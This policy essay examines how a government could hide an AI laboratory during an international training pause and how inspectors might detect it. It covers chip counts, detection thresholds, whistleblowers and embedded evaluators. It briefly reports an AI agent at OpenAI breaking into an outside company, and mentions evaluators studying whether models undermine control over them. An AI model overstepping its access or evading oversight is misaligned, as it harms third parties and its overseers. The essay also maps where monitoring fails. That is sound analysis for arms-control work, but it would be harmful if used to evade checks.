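Companies would keep most of their researchers during a pause of several months because they would want to resume quickly. The staff could work on safety, serve existing models and plan the next one. This would keep their skills fresh, so a government could redirect a complete team at short notice throughout the pause.

If companies kept their researchers through a pause of several months, a government would gain less by cheating, because its rivals would still have their people when the pause ended. Inspectors could also keep track of researchers more easily if they stayed in known jobs. In a pause of several years, companies might let many researchers go, and a government could then hire them without taking them from anyone who would notice.

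### AI agents as a replacement for staff

AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, now do much of the programming at AI companies. A covert laboratory could run thousands of copies that need no clearance, housing or salary. It could download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 and run it on its own chips, to avoid relying on a foreign company's service that might record its activity. Scher notes that AI systems are trivial to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers.

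Recent evidence that agents can do research, and not only write code, is impressive. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested models on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. A laboratory short of chips would benefit from this skill. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97%. Two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar time, five to seven days.

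It is less clear that this speeds up a whole laboratory. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and investment in the organisation. In an interview published on November 29, however, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI that helps to build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported.

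Both statements may be true if AI's help offset something else that was slowing the company down, or if that help became important only with the most recent models. The October statement deserves more weight because it is based on measurements. The evidence was also mixed in the summer. According to Fist and colleagues, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, while Anthropic's latest Mythos models were on a steeper trend on the company's own benchmarks.

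Even if agents are as good as the best experimental results suggest, a covert laboratory would get less out of them than an open company does. Agents run on the same chips as training. If a laboratory with 100,000 chips gave 30% of them to its agents, a training run planned for 90 days on the full cluster would take about 129. Research also needs chips for the experiments the agents design. The AI Futures Project guesses in *Plan A* that with a tenth of the compute for research, AI-driven progress would be about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

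A pause would also stop the supply of better agents. The efficiency that Jaffe and Sherburn measured has doubled about every three months since December 2025 because companies kept releasing new models. Once they paused, the covert laboratory would be limited to the agents that already existed until it trained a better one itself.

AI agents would reduce the number of people a covert laboratory needs, perhaps from a few hundred to fewer than a hundred. They would save less time than this suggests, because a vetting office can check many people at once. If each check takes six months, 50 people will wait about as long as 200. The main advantage of a small team is that it is easier to fill with people who are already cleared, willing and used to working together. The laboratory would still need technicians to replace broken chips and experienced people to decide when an expensive run was going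 wrong. It would also need somebody to watch the agents, since one that broke into an outside company, as OpenAI's did in the summer of 2026, could reveal the laboratory.

### The months for each step

The ranges below compare a new team recruited from outside with an existing team that a government moves as a unit. A published figure supports each range marked "documented", while ranges marked "judged" are informed guesses. All the published figures come from the United States, and none comes from a covert AI project.

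| Step | New team, months | Existing team, months | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose leaders and decide who may know | 1–2 | 0.5–1 | Judged |
| Find and hire staff | 3–6 | 0–1 | Documented for a new team (LawAI), judged for an existing one |
| Vet staff | 1–2 if they start early, 6.5–8 in full | 0–2 | Full vetting documented (ClearanceJobs), the rest judged |
| Move and equip staff | 1–2 | 1–2 | Judged, though LawAI documents a few weeks for computers and access |
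| Learn to work together under secrecy | 1–3 | 0.5–1 | Judged |
| All steps, one after another | 7–21 | 2–7 | Sum of the rows above |

The table leaves out full protection against foreign spies because a laboratory could start work without it. Harris and Harris expect that protection to take months to years. Some steps can overlap, which would bring the total for a new team close to the six to eighteen months that the histories of open laboratories suggest. A new team would therefore be unlikely to do anything useful in a six-month pause.

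An existing team might be ready in two months. Organisational friction would then no longer be the main delay, because converting an empty building takes at least four months even at xAI's pace, and the team would have to wait for chips and electricity. To put the team to work sooner, the government would need a data centre that was already running and that inspectors either didn't know about or weren't checking.

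## Covert laboratories prepared before the pause, and how far they could get

A government that wants to cheat on a pause can start preparing before it begins. International agreements take a long time to negotiate, and outsiders usually know about the talks. Twenty months passed between the interim nuclear agreement with Iran in November 2013 and the final one in July 2015. Trump and Xi have been discussing AI since May 2026. A government that expects such talks to end in a pause can start collecting chips and choosing researchers immediately, without breaking any agreement.

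A year's notice would remove most of the protection that set-up time gives. If a government starts setting up a covert laboratory 12 months before a six-month pause, and set-up takes a year or less, the laboratory can train models for the whole pause. If set-up takes 15 months, the laboratory can train only during the last three months of the pause, and if set-up takes 18 months, it cannot train during the pause at all.

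A government that prepares early has to set aside chips that its own companies could otherwise use while the race is still on. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A reserve of 100,000 would take up less than 4% of the central estimate, which a determined government could spare. Once the laboratory is ready, the limits are how much computing power it can hide and how much progress it can make with it.

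### How many chips a state could hide

The most detailed published estimate comes from Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international slowdown. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents the plan as a year-by-year scenario. In 2029, shortly before racing companies would have built superintelligence, the United States and China make a deal that delays it until 2040. After a temporary halt, companies in many countries resume training stronger models, but only in data centres that both governments can inspect and under a capability limit that rises slowly. All AI research is public. The AI Futures Project recommends the plan without expecting governments to adopt it, but intends the scenario as a prediction of what would happen if they did.

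A covert laboratory would have to keep its chips out of a worldwide count. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments would put auditors in the factories and control where new chips went. They would find older chips by looking for large data centres and tracing sales through the manufacturers' customer records. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the project expects these methods to account for 98.5% of existing chips. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that their owners could declare.

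A supplement to the plan estimates, with 80% confidence, that China would secretly hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute when the deal began, without having given the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently and that China starts an equally competent diversion effort a year before the deal. The supplement considers it probable that an American effort could hide a similar amount, but analyses that case less closely.

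Three central figures for the covert laboratory's compute look inconsistent. The supplement's median was about 1.5 million H100e when the plan came out, one author has put the median at roughly 0.5% of world compute, and a branch of the scenario gives the laboratory only about 500,000 H100e. The first two are probably the same estimate. The scenario's world stock is about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, and if it grew by half before the deal took effect, 1.5 million would be 0.5% of the resulting 300 million.

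The 500,000 figure is an assumption for one branch of the story. It is about 0.2% of the world's stock, which is within the 80% interval but near the bottom. One of the authors has pointed out that the 1.5 million figure does not account for detection, and a government worried about detection might well hide fewer chips than it could.

All of these figures rest heavily on judgement, and the top of the team's interval is 14 times the bottom. Team members had different intuitions about covert laboratories while writing the plan, and they say they are still very uncertain.

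For a pause that began now, the same percentages would mean far fewer chips. ChinaTalk uses Epoch AI's estimate of about 20 million H100e worldwide, though the total has presumably grown since then with new purchases. Of 20 million, 0.1% is 20,000, 0.5% is 100,000 and 1.4% is 280,000.

However, the percentages could be higher today. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers have brought 660,000 H100e into China. That is about 3% of the world's compute, more than twice the top of Plan A's interval. By the time of the deal in Plan A, the same chips would be only 0.2% or 0.3% of a much larger stock. If a pause started before anyone had traced these chips, it would leave more room for diversion than the plan allows for.

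### Why a year of progress could take more than ten

In the branch of the scenario with a covert Chinese laboratory, the laboratory doesn't build superintelligence until about 2044. Companies that kept racing would have built it about a year after the deal takes full effect, in early 2030. One reader asked why a year of work should take the laboratory more than ten years, especially if it could read everyone else's research.

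One of the plan's authors replied that compute drives much of the progress, and that the laboratory has very little of it. In the scenario, about 100 million of the 200 million H100e are used for AI research and development. The laboratory has 500,000, about 1/200 as many.

A shortage of chips slows research because a laboratory can run fewer experiments and fewer AI agents. By 2029 in the scenario, AI agents do much of the research, and a covert laboratory could run only a tiny fraction of the enormous number behind a normal year of progress. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, applies the same reasoning to whole countries. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and Parrack argues that this increasingly becomes an advantage in speed and manpower as AI improves.

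Even a much milder shortage of compute could cause a long delay. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) consider a rule limiting companies to using 15% of their compute to make models more capable, starting in January 2027. They roughly estimate that it would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year. In their illustrative example, a company initially uses 64% of its compute this way, so the rule would leave it with just under a quarter of its usual research compute, which is still far more than a covert laboratory would have.

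The AI Futures Project's guess that a tenth of the compute makes AI-driven progress six times slower allows a rough check on the ten years. Suppose that each further tenfold cut has the same effect. Suppose also that half of the world's AI compute goes to research and that five leading developers share it equally, so that each has 10% of the world's total. Then, for a laboratory with a hidden share s of world compute,

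slowdown = (10% / s)^0.78,

where 0.78 is the base-10 logarithm of 6. The project's range for the guess, from 3.5 to 8 times slower, gives exponents between 0.54 and 0.90.

At the median share of 0.5%, the laboratory has a twentieth of a leading developer's compute and works about 10 times more slowly (range 5 to 15). The scenario's laboratory has 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the stock at the start of 2029, which makes it about 18 times slower (range 7 to 28). The scenario assumes that one year of work takes 14 years, which is within both ranges, so the author's reply holds up reasonably well.

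Astral Codex Ten reports that a laboratory with 1.5% of the world's compute would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. That seems too long if the advantage is only a year of normal progress away, because the formula gives about four and a half years for a share that large. The estimate may combine the chip count of an unusually large covert laboratory with the timetable of a small one.

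The formula extrapolates from a guess about a tenfold shortage to shortages of twenty or forty times, and it leaves out the help that the laboratory would get from public research and its own improving models. Scher's evidence also suggests that much useful research needs few chips. All of this could make the laboratory faster than the formula predicts. But one commenter on the plan thought that most chips would fail after about five years, and a laboratory that couldn't replace them would lose its computing power long before the project was finished.

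A single discovery could also invalidate this calculation. Another commenter started from an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly as many as one H100. By that measure, 1.5 million H100e could run more than a million human-level minds, if anyone knew how to write the software. A small laboratory is less likely to make such a discovery than the rest of the field, but under Plan A it would hear about one made elsewhere.

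The danger also depends on how advanced AI is when development stops. One of the plan's authors thinks the risk from covert laboratories looks low if the deal begins a year before AI can do all the programming at an AI company, and lower still if it begins earlier. After that point, the same author finds them much more worrying, because even a slow laboratory would need little further progress.

### What the laboratory starts from

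During a short pause, a laboratory may gain more from the models and methods it can copy on the first day than from anything it trains. Open-weight models are the easiest to get because anyone can download them. The best ones come from Chinese developers, so by Finke's estimate a laboratory that used one would start about seven months behind the American leaders. The gap may be smaller on some tasks, judging by Moonshot's Kimi K3.

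A covert laboratory that stole the weights of the strongest closed model would immediately close a gap that might otherwise take it years. A government whose own companies lead the field could instead order one of them to hand over a copy.

A pause also makes stolen weights valuable for longer. During a race, a stolen model is out of date within months because its owner keeps training better ones, but a pause keeps it at the frontier. Anyone planning a pause should therefore want the leading companies to secure their weights before it starts.

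Protecting weights from a company's own staff takes strict controls. After its contractor Edward Snowden leaked its secrets in 2013, the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, treated every employee as a possible risk, watched for unusual behaviour and required two authorised people to approve sensitive tasks, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* Plan A would go further. According to Astral Codex Ten, its data centres would limit outgoing connections so tightly that copying a model over the network would take decades, and guards would search people for USB drives. Companies seem unlikely to put all of this in place within a few weeks of a government announcing a pause.

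Research ideas are even harder to contain, because a researcher can remember them. One of Plan A's authors has estimated how much of the progress made during a slowdown would leak to covert laboratories in a usable form. The estimate assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data, and the other half from training compute. A laboratory without much compute can get the benefit of other people's only by obtaining the weights that they trained. So

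progress leaked = ½ × (share of algorithms and data leaked) + ½ × (share of weights leaked).

| Rules for research | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | Total progress leaked | Safety-relevant information that reaches the outside world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency: training code and algorithms are public | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency: isolated auditors see the research and pass on agreed safety findings | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
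| Algorithmic security: isolated auditors pass on almost nothing | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The paper's table labels the percentages for algorithms as the shares defended, but the totals are correct only if the percentages are the shares leaked.

Plan A would accept the 38%. It argues that regulators, rival companies and independent researchers can't make good decisions about safety unless they can see how developers train their models. To limit the damage, it would slow the search for better algorithms and get more of the permitted progress from extra chips, which inspectors can count and guards can protect.

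The danger in this policy is that a single important idea can be worth more than years of small improvements. In one episode of *AI 2040*, researchers make a breakthrough in continual learning, which would let a model pick up new abilities while people are using it. Because all research is public, companies everywhere learn of it quickly, and it would be "a huge gift" to any covert laboratory. Regulators in the two countries disagree about how dangerous the breakthrough is, and even if they eventually ban it, a covert laboratory would still know how it works.

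Much less of this kind would leak during a full pause of several months, because the companies would be producing little new frontier research. A covert laboratory could still learn methods the companies had developed earlier and kept secret. If the pause allowed other developers to catch up to the frozen frontier and publish their weights, the laboratory could also download a frontier model. Gan's follower needs a year to catch up, so this risk would be greater in a two-year pause than in a six-month one. Governments could prevent it by banning new open-weight releases near the frontier until the pause ended.

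### Covert laboratories and the collapse of the deal

The author who made the leak estimates doesn't consider covert laboratories the biggest threat to Plan A, and puts the risk that one would overtake the companies inside the deal at about 20%. This includes cases where a laboratory is on course to overtake them and forces the governments to respond. The other main risk is that the deal breaks down or seriously weakens, which a colleague puts at about 50% in the first ten years.

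The author thinks a covert laboratory getting ahead would be about 1.3 times as bad as the deal failing. That makes the comparison roughly 20 × 1.3 = 26 against 50, so the expected damage from the deal collapsing is almost twice as large. These figures are two people's judgements, and they would have to be quite far wrong to reverse this conclusion.

The history of arms control gives some reason to take the collapse of a pause seriously. Astral Codex Ten points out that the nuclear treaties START and New START lasted for decades before tensions over Ukraine led to New START's suspension in 2023 and expiry in 2026. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal less than three years after signing it. In both cases, open political decisions ended the restrictions, without any need for a secret programme.

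If Plan A broke down, the world could also end up more dangerous than before, because the companies would have many more chips to race with. Plan A therefore calls for building the new American data centres in Mongolia and the new Chinese ones in Canada. Neither the United States nor China could easily defend its centres there, and each would be expected to destroy its own if the deal failed. A six-month pause wouldn't need such an elaborate arrangement.

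The same author thinks the chance that a government would seriously try to build a covert laboratory may be low. One commenter argued that leaders frightened enough to agree to a strict deal would be too frightened to cheat on it. Another replied that each country could still gain an advantage by building slightly stronger AI than the deal allowed. If both countries feared AI more, they would agree on a lower limit and then have the same reason to exceed it. This incentive is a good reason for inspections, but it doesn't show that cheating is likely. Governments also keep some promises because they care about their reputation or expect the other side to find out.

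### A pause of months instead of a decade

Under Plan A, a covert laboratory has to overtake companies that are still improving their models. During a pause those companies stop, so any progress beyond the existing frontier puts the laboratory ahead. One of the plan's authors argued, about a longer and stricter pause, that a laboratory with 100,000 hidden chips would gain little advantage under Plan A but might gain an important one if everybody else had stopped for many years.

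A few months is too little time for the same laboratory to get far. The next table applies the formula to a pause that begins when the world has about 20 million H100e. The assumptions that the laboratory is fully ready on the first day and already has the weights of a frontier model both favor the violator.

| Share of world compute hidden | Chips (H100e) | Times slower than a leading developer | Progress in a 6-month pause | Progress in a 24-month pause |
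|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 36 | 5 days | 3 weeks |
| 0.5% | 100,000 | 10 | 18 days | 2.3 months |
| 1.4% | 280,000 | 4.6 | 1.3 months | 5.2 months |
| 3% | 600,000 | 2.5 | 2.4 months | 9.4 months |

Progress is measured in days, weeks or months of a leading developer's normal work. At the median share of 0.5%, the estimate for the six-month pause ranges from 12 to 36 days, depending on how much a chip shortage slows research. The 3% row is an extreme case, in which China gathers nearly as many chips as Epoch AI thinks smugglers have delivered. China would have to take most of them from data centres that companies are using.

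Even a fully prepared laboratory at the top of Plan A's range would gain less than six weeks in a six-month pause. The leading American companies are often further apart than that. The gain would be dangerous mainly if the pause began very close to the point where AI could take over its own development.

The estimates are less reliable for the present than for the scenario, because the formula comes from a guess about AI-driven research and people still direct much of the work at today's companies. A shortage of chips may slow a human team less than it would slow AI-driven research, though a covert laboratory would also have fewer experienced people.

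A short pause is also less likely to collapse for political reasons. If the 50% risk over ten years were spread evenly, the risk in any six months would be about 3%. The actual risk might be lower, because a government that disliked the agreement could wait for it to expire instead of breaking it.

However, a pause that began soon would lack much of the inspection that Plan A's estimate assumes. The plan allows years for tracing chips and moving them into audited data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten, the equipment to monitor what those centres do would take another one to two years to develop. Without that equipment, a large company that secretly kept training in its usual data centres could make almost six months of progress in a six-month pause, compared with 18 days of progress for a covert laboratory with 100,000 H100e.

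## How soon a covert laboratory would be found

During a pause, inspectors would have to find undeclared sites and detect forbidden training at declared laboratories. A declared laboratory already has its chips, staff and code in place, so it could start cheating on the first day, and inspectors would need to catch it within weeks. An unprepared covert laboratory would probably take at least six months to do any useful training. Inspectors would have more time to find it, but they wouldn't know where to look.

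### Chips and satellite images

A search for hidden sites can begin with the chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Further work could probably account for most of the 3.36 million, which would leave roughly a million chips with no known owner, about ten times as many as a cluster of 100,000 would need.

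Even when inspectors know who owns a chip, they may not know where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15% of the chips, because it includes only sites large enough to confirm from public sources. Governments could locate many more with sales records and intelligence. New chips are easier to follow, because auditors could record each one as it left the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips as the main method. It describes searching for buildings as less reliable, though possibly effective for sites with more than 50,000 chips.

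Satellites can spot a large data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. They can reliably detect undisguised sites above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100e, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. A site of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs a row of cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger buildings. A site with a tenth of the computing power has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a hotel's.

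The 10 MW figure rests on one small study, in which Joshua Clymer tested software for recognising data centres in satellite images. The software recognised every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The results can't show where between 3.2 and 10 MW the method starts to fail. The success rate also leaves out false alarms, which would matter a great deal when searching a whole country. However, intelligence agencies may have better images and methods than an independent researcher.

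The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more cautious, finding that satellite images are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. It concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. In April 2025, the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. Images from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The same spring, photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site, which had permits for 15. In both cases the observers already knew where to look. A government hiding a laboratory could also refuse to let foreign aircraft fly over.

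Electricity records could help narrow the search, because a data centre uses a large, unusually steady amount of power. But hundreds of ordinary data centres have similar loads, as do some factories and cryptocurrency mines. Inspectors would also need to get the records from utilities, which a cheating government could control.

Disguise makes all of these methods less reliable. *How to Catch a GPU* can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although it describes a site of 100,000 as difficult to conceal. Plan A's median estimate of what China could divert would come to about 100,000 H100e if a pause began now, so inspectors couldn't be sure of finding a laboratory of the most plausible size.

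Smaller sites are harder to find but less dangerous. By the rough formula used earlier for Plan A, a laboratory with 10,000 H100e would work about 60 times more slowly than a leading developer, so it would make about 12 days of normal progress in a two-year pause. Several such sites working together could do more, but each would need its own staff and suppliers, any of whom might reveal the project.

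### People who might talk

In June 2026, Scher catalogued 28 mechanisms that might help to enforce a ban on frontier AI research. Eight are for covert projects, 12 are for declared laboratories, and five are for checking what declared chips are doing. The other three would keep dangerous models, methods and data from spreading. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective against covert projects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to work well.

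Methods that rely on insiders may matter most because insiders know what a laboratory is for. A satellite analyst may see a building that could be a warehouse, and an auditor may find that some chips are missing, but an employee can explain what the laboratory is training and who ordered it. Disguising the building doesn't fool the people who work there, and it may require more contractors who could talk. Ordinary frontier models involve many people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 listed contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts probably exclude the people who built and maintained the data centres.

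A whistleblower needs a safe way to make contact and a good reason to take the risk. Scher suggests anonymous channels, large rewards and asylum for the whistleblower's family. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also meet employees in person regularly, which would make it harder for a government to stop them from reporting. In interviews, even loyal employees may contradict one another or fail to explain what they have been working on. Lie detectors would add little, since scientists haven't established that they are reliable for screening.

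How soon a covert laboratory would be found depends heavily on how many people work on the project. Suppose each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it in any month. A laboratory with 200 people would then have an even chance of being exposed within three and a half months, and one with 50 people within 14 months. AI agents could therefore help a laboratory stay hidden by reducing the number of staff it needs.

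The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration. The real chance could be far lower in a state that chooses staff for loyalty, watches them and controls who may leave the country. Whistleblower programmes work much better when the government under inspection allows them. Intelligence agencies don't need that government's permission, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own inspections.

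### Inspectors inside declared laboratories

The simplest proposal for declared laboratories is to have American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's frontier companies and data centres. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) calls this whole-lab inspection. Inspectors could question employees, examine equipment, and read the companies' messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but they couldn't change anything. Companies already keep most of these records. Inspectors could use AI agents to search them and then examine anything suspicious themselves.

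Inspectors would start with the jobs that used the most compute. A forbidden pretraining run would occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so anyone with complete records should notice it within days. Small experiments and post-training are harder to judge, because permitted safety research uses many of the same methods. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors could check which abilities the training data was meant to improve and measure how much more capable a model became. These checks would take longer than spotting a large pretraining run and lead to more disputes.

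The proposal is weakest if the records are incomplete. A company acting under government orders might keep forbidden work off the systems inspectors can read. Inspectors would then need an independent check, such as comparing a site's electricity use with the jobs in its logs. They could also insist that owners switch off any chips whose use is unaccounted for. Checking that a chip is off requires no new technology, and it reveals much less about a company than reading its code.

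Outside evaluators have recently begun working inside two American companies. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators had desks and computers at the company. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can make them remove certain sensitive information, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

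METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. A rival government probably wouldn't do that during a pause, so it would want its own inspectors to see the evidence.

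OpenAI has granted narrower access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The six may publicly explain the limits on their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests.

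In September, Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but thought OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's promise.

Amodei has called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this and disagrees, arguing that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. This objection is decisive for a treaty, because the inspectors would have to answer to the other government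 or a joint body, and a company must not be able to send them away.

None of these evaluators is checking for violations of a pause, but the programmes show how quickly a willing company can give them access. METR's team was working inside Anthropic within about five weeks of the company's pledge, and OpenAI announced its pilot about nine weeks after Altman's promise.

### What could start within weeks

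The table shows the earliest realistic start for each main measure. The estimates in the last three rows come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and the others are judgements based on what already exists.

| Measure | Earliest start | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and national intelligence | At once, without the other side's consent | Large building projects, unusual purchases, missing researchers |
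| Whistleblower channels and interviews | Within weeks | Violations that staff report or fail to hide |
| Inspectors at declared laboratories and data centres | Within weeks of an agreement | Large forbidden training runs |
| Register of chips and their locations | Within a year | Chips missing from known stocks |
| Monitoring devices added to existing chips | Two to three years | Forbidden use of declared chips |
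| Security features in new chips | At least two years, plus more than a year to replace most older chips | Where new chips are and what they do |

The technical measures take so long because engineers have to make them secure against a government that owns the chips and can take them apart. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes devices that would record the data passing between chips or measure how much electricity the chips use. The best recording devices would require changes to the hardware around the chips. Monitoring every chip precisely could take millions of devices, though one per rack might be enough if inspectors accepted larger errors.

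The estimates in the table date from late 2024, so work begun then might have produced something by now. But in 2026, Plan A still estimated that the equipment was one to two years away. A six-month pause that began soon would end before any of it was ready, so inspectors would have to rely on people, existing records and switched-off chips.

The time needed to agree on access is much harder to predict. A company can decide by itself to invite six evaluators in, but two rival governments would have to negotiate what foreign inspectors could see, where they could go and who would pay them. If they settled this only after the pause began, the pause might be half over before any inspector entered a data centre.

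### How long past programmes stayed hidden

Past secret weapons programmes are the best available evidence of how long detection takes. The table shows how long it took the outside world to learn of each programme or site, though some governments knew earlier.

| Programme or site | Work began | Exposed | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's centrifuge programme | 1985 | August 2002 | 17 years |
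| Iran's Natanz enrichment plant | About 2000 | August 2002 | About 2 years |
| Iran's Fordow enrichment plant | 2006 or 2007 | September 2009 | 2 to 3 years |
| Soviet Biopreparat | 1973 | October 1989 (to Western governments) | 16 years |

An Iranian opposition group in exile revealed Natanz, and IAEA inspectors first visited in February 2003. The United States, Britain and France announced the discovery of Fordow, which lies inside a mountain, a few days after Iran told the IAEA about it. American officials said at the time that they had been watching the site for several years. Intelligence agencies may therefore find a site long before they discuss it publicly, because an announcement can expose their sources.

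In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The next year it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that secretly developed germ weapons. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, which belonged to the same wider programme, and killed at least 66 people. The United States publicly voiced suspicions in 1980, but the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

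A large staff doesn't guarantee that a secret will come out. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people at its height. If Pasechnik was the first to expose it, each employee's chance of doing so in a given month was probably below one in a million. At that rate, a laboratory with 200 people would have less than a 1% chance of being exposed by an employee within two years. Modern researchers might well talk more readily, though, because most Soviet employees knew only part of the programme and couldn't travel abroad.

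The world learned of Natanz and Fordow before either had enriched any uranium, because both took years to build. A covert AI laboratory in a converted building could begin work within a year. If inspectors took as long to find it as the world took to learn of Natanz, it would by then have been training models for a year or more.

These cases probably make detection look faster than it is, because the table can't include programmes that nobody found. Today's investigators have some advantages, including frequent commercial satellite images and AI tools for searching records. But Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only the chips and data centres leave much physical trace.

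Planners can reasonably assume that inspectors would need one to three years to find a well-disguised site, and perhaps several months to find a large one that nobody had tried to hide. At a declared laboratory, good inspectors with full access should notice a large forbidden run within days or weeks, but they might never notice a few small experiments. These estimates are judgements, and a single defector could shorten any of these times. Even so, a six-month pause would probably end before anybody found a disguised laboratory, so the pause would have to rely mainly on the time needed to set one up.

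### The case against inspection

Inspections meant to detect cheating can also expose secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who used this problem to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a war. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building. An inspector who checked a training cluster could learn how a company trains its models and which sites do military work.

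Daley thinks better technology could make an agreement harder to reach. An analyst with powerful AI tools could infer more secrets from the same data, so each government would want to hand over less. Each would then be less certain that the other was complying and would demand more access. Opponents in both countries could cite the remaining uncertainty as a reason to reject the agreement. Something similar happened in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven. They failed to agree on this and other points, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

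Choussat and Khoja reply that inspectors would learn little that spies couldn't already steal. Employees move between companies, discuss their research on internal messaging systems, and may give in to bribes or threats. This is a fair point about commercial secrets, though a company might still object to handing over everything at once. The argument doesn't apply to military computing, which governments protect much better. Daley suggests designing each check to reveal only whether the inspected side is complying, and letting that side see what the inspectors recorded. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

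A short pause makes inspection somewhat easier, because inspectors mainly have to confirm that nobody is doing a large training run. They don't need to read any code to check chips that are switched off. A military site could be harder to inspect, since its owner might refuse both to switch off its chips and to explain their use. The two governments could exempt a small, agreed amount of military computing, but this would let each of them cheat on that scale.

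Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make a broader attack in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group that is sceptical of arms control. They argue that real verification is nearly impossible against a hostile government, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, which leaves an inspector nothing to count. They also expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts would make American companies obey. They disclose that Claude largely wrote the section containing most of the verification argument, with their editing, but the argument still needs an answer.

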